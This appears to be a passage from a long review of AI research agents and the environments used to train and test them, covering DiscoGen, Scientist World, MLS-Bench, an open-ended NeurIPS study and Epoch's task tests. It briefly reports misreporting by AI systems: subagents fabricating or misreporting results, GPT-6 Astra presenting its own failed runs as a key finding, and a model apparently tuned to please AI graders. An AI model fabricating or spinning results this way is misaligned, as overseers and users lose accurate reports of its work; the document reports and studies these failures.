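With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, 25,600 attempts cost about $500 per problem. One problem was to speed up a GPU program for an operation used in AlphaFold, the protein-structure system. The best program took 1,161 microseconds on an H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. On an older chip, the A100, it was also about twice as fast as the best human entry, although training had used only H100 timings. In mathematics, the method lowered the upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380924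 to 0.380876. It set no record on a second GPU task or on one of the two inequalities tested.

To find out which parts mattered, Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the GPU task with parts removed.

| What training favours | Where attempts start | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| The best attempts | Earlier solutions | 1,203 |
| The average reward | Earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| No training | Earlier solutions | 2,061 |
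| The best attempts | From scratch | 5,274 |
| The average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | From scratch | 5,352 |

The fifth row corresponds to Si and colleagues' main experiment, which trained for the average reward and always started from the same program. On the problem tested here, changing only the objective would have made almost no difference. Building on earlier solutions made by far the largest difference, and once that was in place, the objective also mattered a lot. Each row is apparently a single run on a single problem, but the differences are large.

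*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) is a useful comparison because it improves its best results with ordinary GRPO. It trained an eight-billion-parameter model on open mathematical problems and kept a database of up to 10,000 earlier programs for the model to build on, penalizing attempts that repeated a program already there. The model packed 26 circles into a square with radii summing to 2.63598308, slightly above the previous best of 2.63598283, which a group of much larger models had found.

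ThetaEvolve also beat Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on this problem without training, so the record alone isn't evidence that training helps. The better evidence is that runs with reinforcement learning consistently did better than runs without it across two models and four problems, and that the trained models also made faster progress on problems they hadn't trained on. Training from a fixed starting point, as Si and colleagues did, didn't produce these gains.

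Scoring was easier for both systems because a computer can check a circle packing almost exactly, whereas the loss of a small language model varies with the random seed. An objective that concentrates on the best attempt would also reinforce lucky seeds, so it might work less well on nanoGPT unless the system repeated its most promising experiments.

### The environment, the algorithm or the model?

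The environment made the problem worse. In pre-training, a program earns about 27 times as much reward for running at all as for improving from the starting loss to the best loss that search found. A reward scale that adapts to the model's recent scores, like the one in Frontis-MA1, would widen the reward differences between working programs. Letting the executor repair crashed programs would also help ambitious ideas. But the post-training reward leaves much more room for improvement, from 48.0% to the 69.4% that search reached, and the best result didn't improve there either.

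Capable models disagree about where the bottleneck is. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) used this study to test whether models can pick a good next step. GPT-OSS 120B chose improving the execution agent, which the test counts as correct. Claude Opus 4.5 chose improving the learning objective, arguing that over 90% of ideas already ran. That figure applies to Claude models in the pre-training task, and Qwen3-30B's ideas probably failed much more often. Still, it seems harsh to mark Claude's answer wrong, because Si and colleagues recommend both steps.

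Results also depend on the model. About 40% of Qwen3-30B's first ideas for the pre-training task were already one of the two simple changes, so there was little variety for training to reduce. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares frontier models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimizer. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting program and the human record, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. Running time explains some of the difference, but after 24 hours the figures were still 41% and 8%. None of these models had extra training for the task.

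A small model isn't necessarily a barrier, though. ThetaEvolve worked with an eight-billion-parameter model. *HarnessTTT* (2026) divides the work much as Si and colleagues did: it trains one model to propose how to search, and a frozen nine-billion-parameter model carries out the proposals. The training favours the best proposals. On circle packing, HarnessTTT reached 2.64, compared with 1.17 for an untrained search with the same frozen model.

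The main cause is therefore most likely the learning setup, which trained for the average reward and started every attempt from the same program. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, a later study, comes close to testing this on nanoGPT. It trained a four-billion-parameter model that builds on its own earlier attempts, while a separate frontier model wrote the code. Its method, which penalizes each experiment for the time it takes, finished 85.7% further below the target loss than ordinary reinforcement learning did in the same setup. However, the paper reports the average across parallel attempts, so it doesn't show whether the best result improved.

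A direct test would keep Qwen3-30B and the original executor, let the model build on its best earlier programs, and compare optimizing for the average result across attempts with optimizing for the best one. At the original scale, each of the two pre-training runs could take another 29,000 GPU-hours.

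## DiscoGen and Scientist World: research tasks generated in large numbers

In the nanoGPT and GRPO tasks, each training run used a single research problem, so a model could learn what works on that problem without getting better at research in general. Training the general skill takes many different problems, and hand-built research gyms contain few. MLGym, which Nathani and colleagues released in 2025, has 13 tasks, and an agent trained on them could simply learn what works on each one.

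Published papers are an obvious source of new problems, but turning them into tasks by hand is slow. For Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, the starting point was 1,387 papers highlighted at major conferences in 2025. A language model extracted basic facts about each paper, and filters for public code, public data and modest GPU needs left 90. The researchers then went through these by hand and kept five, preferring depth to breadth. In each paper's code they left the datasets, the evaluation scripts and the earlier methods, and removed the paper's own method. The agent has to invent a replacement, and its score is

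score = agent's result / paper's result

This ratio can make a poor result look good. In the continual learning task, where a network must learn new classes without forgetting old ones, the paper's method reached 88.01% accuracy and the best earlier method reached 86.75%. Submitting the earlier method unchanged would score 0.99. The agent's best run reached 80.42%, which scores 0.91 but is well below the accuracy of the earlier method, which the agent already had.

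An agent based on GPT-5 beat the best earlier method in only one of 15 runs. In that run, on explaining the predictions of time-series models, the ratio of the agent's score to the paper's averaged 1.07 over two metrics. The agent scored 0.589 on the first, against the paper's 0.463, but its 0.525 on the second was below both the paper's 0.602 and the earlier method's 0.573. Whether its method is better depends on which metric matters more. Telling the agent the main idea of each task's paper didn't get it past the earlier methods on any task, so Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out experiments was a bigger obstacle than having ideas. GPT-5 is now old, and newer models probably do much better.

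A language model can also write the tasks. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) started with 1,000 topics, found suitable data for 914 and ended up with 555 working tasks. To pass the check, a task only had to run and return a finite score. GPT-5 never beat the starting program on 195 of the 555, and it's hard to know how many of those are difficult and how many leave nothing to improve. Training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate GPT-5's attempts at the tasks raised its overall MLGym score from 0.89 to 0.97, although the trained model's score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.07.

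### How DiscoGen reaches 99 billion tasks

*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoGen, which creates tasks by combining parts. It covers 14 areas of machine learning and splits the code for each area into modules, such as the loss function, the optimizer and the network. A short settings file specifies which modules the agent must write, which datasets it can experiment on, and which stay hidden until the final test. The agent starts from either a working baseline or an empty module, and the goal can be performance, speed or low energy use.

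For an area with m modules, d datasets and b versions of the underlying code, the number of tasks is

N = 2 · 3 · b · (2ᵐ − 1) · (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

The 2 is the number of starting points, and the 3 is the number of goals. The first bracket is the number of ways to choose at least one module. The second is the number of ways to make each dataset visible, hidden or unused, with at least one visible and one hidden. The greenhouse-gas prediction area has two modules, four datasets and one version of the code, which gives 6 × 3 × 50 = 900 tasks.

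DiscoGen has about 99 billion tasks, but 98% of them come from one area, multi-agent reinforcement learning, which has 17 datasets. The median area has about 60,000 tasks. Many tasks are also nearly identical, differing only in whether one dataset is hidden or unused. The number of areas and modules is therefore a better measure of its variety than the number of tasks, and Goldie and colleagues recommend sampling the areas evenly.

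### One task, from Ant to Craftax

In one example, the agent has to invent the loss function and the network for a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The files for both start with only their inputs and outputs defined, and the optimizer and training loop are fixed. The agent can experiment on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and Freeway, a simple video game.

The agent might begin with a textbook loss function and a small network, train a policy on both problems, then use the scores to revise the code. Once it finishes, DiscoGen restores the fixed files, which undoes any tampering. It then uses the agent's loss function and network to train policies from scratch on Pusher (a simulated robot arm) and Craftax (a survival game). Only the results on these two count. If the agent hard-coded the size of Ant's inputs into its network, the program will probably crash on Pusher.

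DiscoGen repeats the whole training process on a problem the agent didn't know about. This is a harder test than the hidden test set of a Kaggle competition, which contains new examples from the same dataset.

Goldie and colleagues tested three open models on a fixed set of tasks called DiscoBench. They compared the models' algorithms with standard ones using Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

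| Algorithms written by | Valid runs, one module to write | Valid runs, all modules to write | Rating on visible datasets | Rating on hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (standard algorithms) | – | – | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.3% | 40.5% | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 55.2% | 39.3% | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 17.8% | 892 | 931 |

A gap of 146 points on the hidden datasets means that the standard algorithms would beat DeepSeek's in about 70% of comparisons. On the visible datasets they would win about 64%, so DeepSeek's algorithms did somewhat worse against them on new problems. GPT-OSS shows the opposite pattern, so these results are weak evidence of overfitting. Many runs failed for simpler reasons, such as syntax errors or code that only fits the visible data.

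In this study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote DeepSeek's instructions 30 times in response to DeepSeek's results, using between one and 30 different tasks. No model's weights were trained.

| Tasks used to improve the instructions | Visible datasets | Hidden datasets | Hidden datasets in new areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

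As one would hope, more tasks led to better algorithms on hidden datasets, even in areas that the rewriting never used. The gain in those areas was only 41 points, which corresponds to winning 56% of comparisons, and the confidence intervals overlap.

### What new datasets and scales add to a reward

The version of the instructions based on five tasks has the highest rating on visible datasets but the second-lowest on hidden datasets, so choosing by the visible ratings would have selected the wrong instructions. Reinforcement learning would make the same mistake repeatedly if its reward came from visible datasets.

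*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly, with 140 tasks. In each, the agent changes one component of a machine-learning system, and the evaluation runs the new method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. On each metric, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The task score is the geometric mean over the settings, which penalizes uneven results. For example, scores of 80, 80 and 10 have an average of 57 but a geometric mean of 40.

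In one experiment, Lyu and colleagues hid one of three settings and optimised hard against the other two, using evolutionary search and, separately, TTT-Discover, which trains a model on a single problem. Scores on the visible settings held steady or rose, while scores on the hidden one fell. In the main tests, where an agent could run at most three evaluations, most models instead narrowed the gap between their scores on the familiar settings and on an unusual one. A few rounds of revision therefore seem fairly safe, but optimising against the same few settings for a long time, as reinforcement learning does, is risky.

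Hidden datasets don't fully solve this problem in training, because a dataset that DiscoGen hides in one task may be visible in the next. In the greenhouse-gas area, a model would soon have practised on all four datasets, including any that the current task hides. A fair final test therefore needs whole areas that were left out of training, like the ones in the last column of the table above.

Testing at a larger scale takes more compute than testing on another dataset of the same size. When a full experiment would take too much compute, Lyu and colleagues shrink it only as far as they can without changing the published ranking of known methods. This is a sensible minimum requirement, since a small experiment that ranks known methods wrongly would also reward the wrong new ones. But it doesn't guarantee that a new method's advantage will hold at a larger scale, because it checks only methods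 whose ranking is already known.

Most agents also struggled to choose model sizes themselves. In five tasks on pre-training language models, the agent normally gets three full training runs at 345 million parameters. Lyu and colleagues let it use the compute from the first two runs to train models of any of four sizes, which is enough for about 13 runs at 51 million parameters on the same amount of text. Four of the five agents did worse when given this choice, while GPT-5.4 improved.

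Across the whole benchmark, the best human methods average 42.6, which is below 50 because no single method wins in every setting. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8. These were leading models in early 2026, and their successors may have closed the gap.

### Scientist World: from 124,816 papers to 1,000 environments

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, November 2026) presents Scientist World, a system that automates the work the ResearchGym team did by hand. It turns papers into environments without human review. A language model, MiniMax M2.7, selected the papers.

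| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| AI papers posted between January 2025 and March 2026 | 124,816 |
| Rated at least 75 out of 100 for quality, based on the opening pages | 33,393 |
| Analysed in detail before the budget ran out | 21,354 |
| Proposes a method and looks feasible to reproduce | 8,987 |
| Selected for conversion | 1,000 |

The last step ranks papers by

u = √((q/10) · (1 − r/10))

where q is the paper's quality and r the difficulty of reproducing it, both out of 10. A good paper that is fairly easy to reproduce (q = 8, r = 4) gets 0.69, while an excellent but difficult one (q = 9, r = 8) gets 0.42. Lu and colleagues then balance the selection across topics.

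Agents in four roles build each environment. The reproducer implements the paper's method and runs it until the results support the main claim. The designer writes the problem statement, the rules and two sets of tests, one visible and one hidden. The packager makes sure everything runs on another machine, and the verifier looks for mistakes. Several models take turns, so one model's blind spots don't affect the whole environment.

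One of the papers replaces layer normalization, a standard part of transformers, with a simpler operation called Dynamic Tanh. The original experiments train large image classifiers for 300 epochs. The builders used a smaller network and 50 classes of images, and confirmed that Dynamic Tanh still slightly outperformed layer normalization. The task is to find a way to train such networks without the usual normalization, and the problem statement doesn't mention the paper's solution. A new method may not use extra data or pretrained weights, and its parameter count must stay within 5% of the original's. The verifier found and fixed a problem in the evaluation code, which loaded the reproduced model and would have given away the solution.

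For this environment, the designer split the validation images of each class into a visible half and a hidden half. This can catch a method tuned to particular images, but it doesn't test whether the method works on other datasets or in larger networks, which DiscoGen and MLS-Bench try to test. In the notes, the designer calls the split moderate and suggests hiding whole classes for a stronger test.

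All 1,000 selected papers apparently became environments, although later agents sent 37% of them back at least once. This success rate might reflect careful selection, or checks that are too easy to pass. One automatic check allows differences of up to 0.3, so it accepts a reproduced accuracy of 0.60 when the paper reports 0.85. In 82% of the environments, the reproduced method beats the paper's baselines. The rest either had no baseline to compare with or didn't show the paper's advantage.

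### What it means to beat the paper

Lu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten environments that need little computation. Agents beat the reproduced result in 84% of attempts when they started from the paper's method and in 74% when they had to design a method from scratch. Only 8% and 5% of attempts, respectively, improved the visible score but fell below the paper's method on the hidden tests. Claude Fable 5 was best at improving existing methods, and Claude Fable 5.1 at designing new ones.

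Lu and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as surpassing human researchers 74% of the time. The agents beat another agent's smaller reproduction of the original experiment, and the human authors never tuned their method for that smaller version. Building the median environment took less than half a GPU-hour, while each attempt to beat the result could use up to 30. The amount of computation an agent used had almost no relation to its score, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the wins. But even a little tuning can help a method that nobody has tuned for the task. Some models may also have memorized the papers, which are between several months and almost two years old. A more convincing test would compare the winning methods with the authors' own code at the original scale.

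The size of the gains is also hard to judge from the published score, called Frontier-Normalized Improvement. With a single metric, it is

FNI = 100 · δ / (σ · b)

where δ is the gain over the reproduced method, σ is the standard deviation of the gains made by a fixed group of reference models, and b is the average size of those models' gains after dividing by σ. If three reference models gain 1, 2 and 3 points of accuracy, σ is 1 and b is 2, so a new model that gains 3 points scores 150. If they gain 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 points, a gain of 0.03 also scores 150. The score is useful for ranking models, but it can't separate an important discovery from a negligible one.

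### Training an eight-billion-parameter model on recorded results

Lu and colleagues also used the environments to train Qwen3-8B to propose ideas. They first trained the model to imitate 1,000 examples from earlier attempts, then used a version of GRPO to train it on 1,500 ideas whose results were already known. This avoids the need to run new experiments during training, which were the main expense in the nanoGPT study.

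For the final test, the model proposed one idea for each of ten new papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out each idea. The median FNI was 41 before training, 84 after imitation and 106 after reinforcement learning. The corresponding averages were 51, 63 and 90.

Unlike in the nanoGPT study, the model had to come up with ideas for problems it hadn't trained on, so this is encouraging evidence that the skill transfers. But the evidence comes from only ten ideas per version of the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was also told to follow each idea faithfully, so a bad idea could hold it back. The reference models average about 100 without any help, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have done as well with its own ideas. Training may therefore have taught the small model mostly to avoid bad suggestions. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol choose its own ideas for the same ten papers would show whether that is the case.

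### Predicting an experiment's result

A collection of past experiments can also help decide which new ones to run. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 results that took about 172,000 GPU-hours to produce, from nine research environments. They gave Claude Opus 5 a description of an environment and a proposed change, such as a different optimizer, and asked it to predict the gain. They did not update the model's weights, but in some tests they added records of earlier experiments to the prompt.

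They measured how well the predictions ranked the proposals with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for guessing.

| | Records from the same environment | Records from other environments |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Correlation with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Reduction in the gain lost when picking 3 of 16 experiments | 58% | 52% |
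| Increase in the best gain after eight rounds | 15.8% | 11.6% |

The first three rows show averages over five environments, which differ between the two columns. The last row comes from a single environment, where the model picked three experiments per round for a total of 24.

Records from other environments therefore help, but most of the improvement over picking at random comes from the model's general knowledge. In the tests with other environments, three experiments picked at random missed the best available result by 0.0111 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Claude's picks missed it by 0.0025 without records and by 0.0012 with them.

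General knowledge also protects against misleading records. Muon, a newer optimizer, had helped in several environments, so a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of it would help in nanochat too. But nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made results worse by 0.036. Claude, without any records, predicted that they would get worse by 0.035.

The test shows only narrow transfer, since all five environments train small language models of 100 to 190 million parameters to predict the next token. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown transfer beyond this kind of pre-training. They also didn't test whether small experiments can predict the results of much larger ones, which would be far more valuable to a laboratory.

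### Which research can become an environment

Every problem in these collections has a program that already runs, an experiment that finishes fairly quickly, and a metric fixed in advance. This excludes a lot of research. Scientist World includes only papers that propose a method and measure an improvement, which leaves out theory, new datasets, new benchmarks and papers whose contribution is a finding. This filter would exclude both *MLE-bench* and *PaperBench*, although they changed what other researchers work on.

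The rules inside an environment further limit the kinds of research it rewards. Scientist World scores quantities such as the number of arithmetic operations instead of running time, which varies between machines. A GPU program that does the same arithmetic in half the time would get no credit for the speedup, even though TTT-Discover's best results included a program of this kind. Limits on computation also exclude methods that only help in large training runs.

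Scientist World, like PaperGym, draws on published papers, which favour ideas that worked, so an agent can assume that an improvement over the simple baselines exists. Researchers usually can't assume this and have to decide when to abandon an idea that keeps failing. An agent trained only on problems with known solutions gets little practice at that decision.

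## Agents on research questions without a metric

On an open research question, the researcher has to decide when an idea has failed and what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this. The study took questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, and gave an agent six days to write its own paper on each. Researchers from the original teams reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission and rejected both.

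### Two questions and six days

For one question, the agent had to find out whether a language model's personas (its stable patterns of behaviour) can be split into separate traits that people could measure and could control by changing the model's weights.

The other was about TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions on tabular data using labelled examples in its input. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differs from those examples. The agent had to design an alarm that detects such drops and ignores harmless changes in the data. It also had to base the alarm on something specific to models like TabPFN.

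Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had internet access, GPU credits and $3,000 for model calls, and could check its remaining time and money. It could also get reviews of its drafts from three outside AI tools and from a subagent, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The original authors helped set the budgets. The agents had five days, and Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth after both submitted papers that their own reviewer had rated "weak reject".

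| Rating by the original authors | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

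The agents' problems began when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The TabPFN agent used small experiments and, within 14 hours, had ruled out all six approaches it considered. With more than 100 hours left, it committed to a paper arguing that TabPFN's internal signals can't provide the alarm. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, confirmed from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap".

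AI reviews identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised, such as the hand-picked personality traits. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded with extra checks, caveats and narrower claims, but they didn't rethink the project. The personas agent did try one new method on the last day, but it failed. One outside tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

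Kirgis and colleagues describe five recurring failures: misjudging what makes a publishable paper, responding uncreatively to flaws in the design, persisting with dead ends, managing time and money badly, and drifting from instructions. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

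Neither agent hid or distorted results to make its paper look better. They started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence turned out negative. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. However, the agents were not being trained on the reviewers' verdicts, and they might behave differently if a good review were the reward.

To check whether the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found a dataset with a real shift, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for larger experiments or writing. Its paper also reported a negative result and made no new contribution.

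### What twelve coauthors expected

Before the main runs, twelve collaborators predicted the outcome. They knew the scaffold but not the research questions.

| Question | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will the authors rate a paper "weak accept" or better? | Median probability of 30% | No |
| Will the agent reach a more moderate standard? | Median probability of 60% | Some minor findings interested the reviewers |
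| Will it take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't? | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| Will it get stuck in a loop of errors it can't fix? | 9 of 11 said yes | No |
| Will it report results selectively? | 7 of 11 said yes | No evidence of it |
| Will the paper have obvious formatting faults? | 7 of 11 said yes | Yes, both were too long |

The twelve forecasters were too pessimistic about engineering and honesty, and roughly right about judgement. Seven of them named creativity and judgement as the most likely cause of failure. Their estimates of the chance of a good paper varied widely, with two at 10% or less and one at 95%.

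In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it misbehave more broadly. One minor finding, from the personas agent, was that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, considered the result significant because it was unexpected.

### What two rejections can support

Two failures are very weak evidence of how often agents fail, since an agent that produced an acceptable paper half of the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time. The logs are more informative than the count because they show similar mistakes on two unrelated questions, and again with a different model and scaffold. The papers also weren't close to acceptable.

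The study didn't ask human researchers to answer the same questions in six days, and the original authors spent months on their papers. It therefore shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but not that they did worse than a person would have in the same time. The agents also had to hand in a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative result.

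The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. In a side comment that he wouldn't have put in a real review, Africa said the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A blind reviewer would not have had that point in mind. But blind review can be inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

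The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team released the reviews and many of the logs so that others can check its interpretation.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, an AI reviewer could supply the missing reward for training agents to avoid these problems. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviewer would need to be tested on good papers too. It would also have to stay reliable during training, which the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments did not.

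### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement separately from the ability to carry out a project. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research, picks the better one, and scores a point if it agrees with experienced safety researchers. The researchers rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the labels the researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs.

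The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced researcher. A model guessing on all 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5 did barely better than guessing. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researcher is too large to explain by chance in the choice of pairs.

In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These results give no sign of improvement, although models got much better at many other things in the same period. The test has too few pairs to establish that the newer models judge research worse than Fable 5 does.

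A low score is harder to interpret, because the labels record which proposal experts preferred before anyone had run either project. If the experts' favourite turned out to be the better project in 80% of pairs, a model that always picked the better project would score only 80%, hardly more than a typical expert. Keeping only strongly held opinions makes the labels more consistent, but it may also remove unusual proposals, whose value is hardest to judge in advance. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also doubted that the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

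Other tests replace expert preference with a later outcome. In *TastyBench*, models predict how quickly papers will gain citations, and they are quite bad at it. Citations measure attention as well as quality, and the test's creators suspect that they are a flawed proxy.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models the literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. It covers six models, four research areas and more than 90,000 proposals. The models adopted the communities' tasks and methods but rarely proposed the concrete approaches that researchers later pursued.

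An idea that appears in no human paper may still be good, so *IdeaTaste* also had experts compare the AI proposals with the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. Those whose ideas no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that most of these ideas were weak rather than overlooked. The comparison somewhat favours the papers, because researchers usually publish an idea only after it has worked.

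### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested models on tasks its staff do, such as planning research projects, designing graphics and drafting short articles. People grade the output against a rubric of what Epoch would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

Six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, at 65%. It warns that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because a person would have to find and fix every mistake.

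One of those mistakes resembles the failures in the NeurIPS study. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Nothing in the task alerted the agent to the error, whereas in a Kaggle competition an error like this usually lowers the score.

In November, Epoch ran another round of tests on six models, two of them new. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests they would be unreliable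 judges.

Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models that tie overall can have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives the previous generation nearly equal overall scores, 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. However, those two models did equally well on Epoch's own tasks, so such differences don't necessarily lead to a 17-point gap.

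Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Training against judge models could cause this, but so could other things, and the evidence is one commentator's reading of users' reactions.

### Why these tests don't isolate transfer

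Transfer here means that practice on tasks with a checkable reward improves work on questions without one. The tests above are evidence about transfer because frontier models have almost certainly practised on many checkable tasks. If that practice reliably taught research judgement, Claude Opus 4.8 should have been less likely to drop six approaches in 14 hours.

But the same models also learned from books, papers, human feedback, mathematics and ordinary programming, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of their training used research environments. Their failures could mean that such environments don't teach judgement, that the laboratories used few of them, or that the training helped but not enough to reach the standard of NeurIPS. Good results are just as hard to interpret. Fable 5.2's lead on Epoch's tasks might come from research environments, better human feedback or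 something else.

A controlled test would train several copies of one model with the same amount of computing power. One copy would train on competitions and research gyms, another on mathematics and ordinary coding, and a third on replications graded by a judge model. A copy with no further training would serve as the baseline. All four would work on the same unpublished questions in the same scaffold, and reviewers wouldn't know which copy had written which paper. The copy trained on mathematics and coding matters most because it would help show whether any gain comes from the machine-learning tasks or from more reinforcement learning of any kind.

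Published studies cover parts of this design. Faraday improved on papers from fields it hadn't trained on, but the target result was usually known. Frontis-MA1's gains on NatureBench came from tasks that supply a metric.

The full test would be expensive. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 20% acceptance rate from a 40% one takes roughly 80 questions per model. With four copies of the model and the NeurIPS study's budget of $3,000 per question, the model calls alone could cost $960,000, and each paper would also need an expert reviewer. Small models would be cheaper, but they might fail every question, and the results would then reveal nothing about the training.

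Shorter tests of single decisions seem more practical. An agent could receive a half-finished project whose main idea has failed, and experts could judge whether it redesigns the experiment, changes direction or adds another caveat. Comparing copies of the agent with and without training on tasks with a metric, across a few hundred such cases, would show whether that training improves the decisions that went wrong in the NeurIPS study.

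### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. All three also worked on the NeurIPS study, so it is not independent support for their view.

Some of the best evidence for a gap between agents' performance with and without a metric comes from safety research at Anthropic. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in small models. Where a benchmark could measure the behaviour, the agents' best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. One of those methods also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. In the same month, *TASTE* found that models did little better than chance at predicting which safety proposals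 experts prefer. These results contrast sharply, though the tasks differ in more than whether they have a metric.

Scores on open-ended work are rising too. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, from architecture to data analysis, and people judge whether a paying client would accept the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a top success rate of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% when the test came out. The newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so not all of the increase comes from the models. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, the leading Claude model gained 17 points between them, in about a month. Even in the NeurIPS study, Opus 4.8 wrote clearly better papers with extra-high reasoning effort than in trial runs without reasoning.

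*TasteVal* (2026) also supports the optimists. It measures how well models design experiments, and Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the human experts. But *TasteVal* fixes the research problem and scores the outcome, so the model didn't have to decide which question was worth asking.

The two positions are compatible, because open-ended scores can rise while verifiable ones rise faster. We can't show that the gap is growing without a common scale, and 17 points on Epoch's rubric can't be compared with an improvement in mathematics. The trends also differ. Claude improved on Epoch's tasks, OpenAI's leading model stayed at 65%, and newer models did no better on *TASTE*. Epoch also removed a chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average score lower and hides some of the progress.

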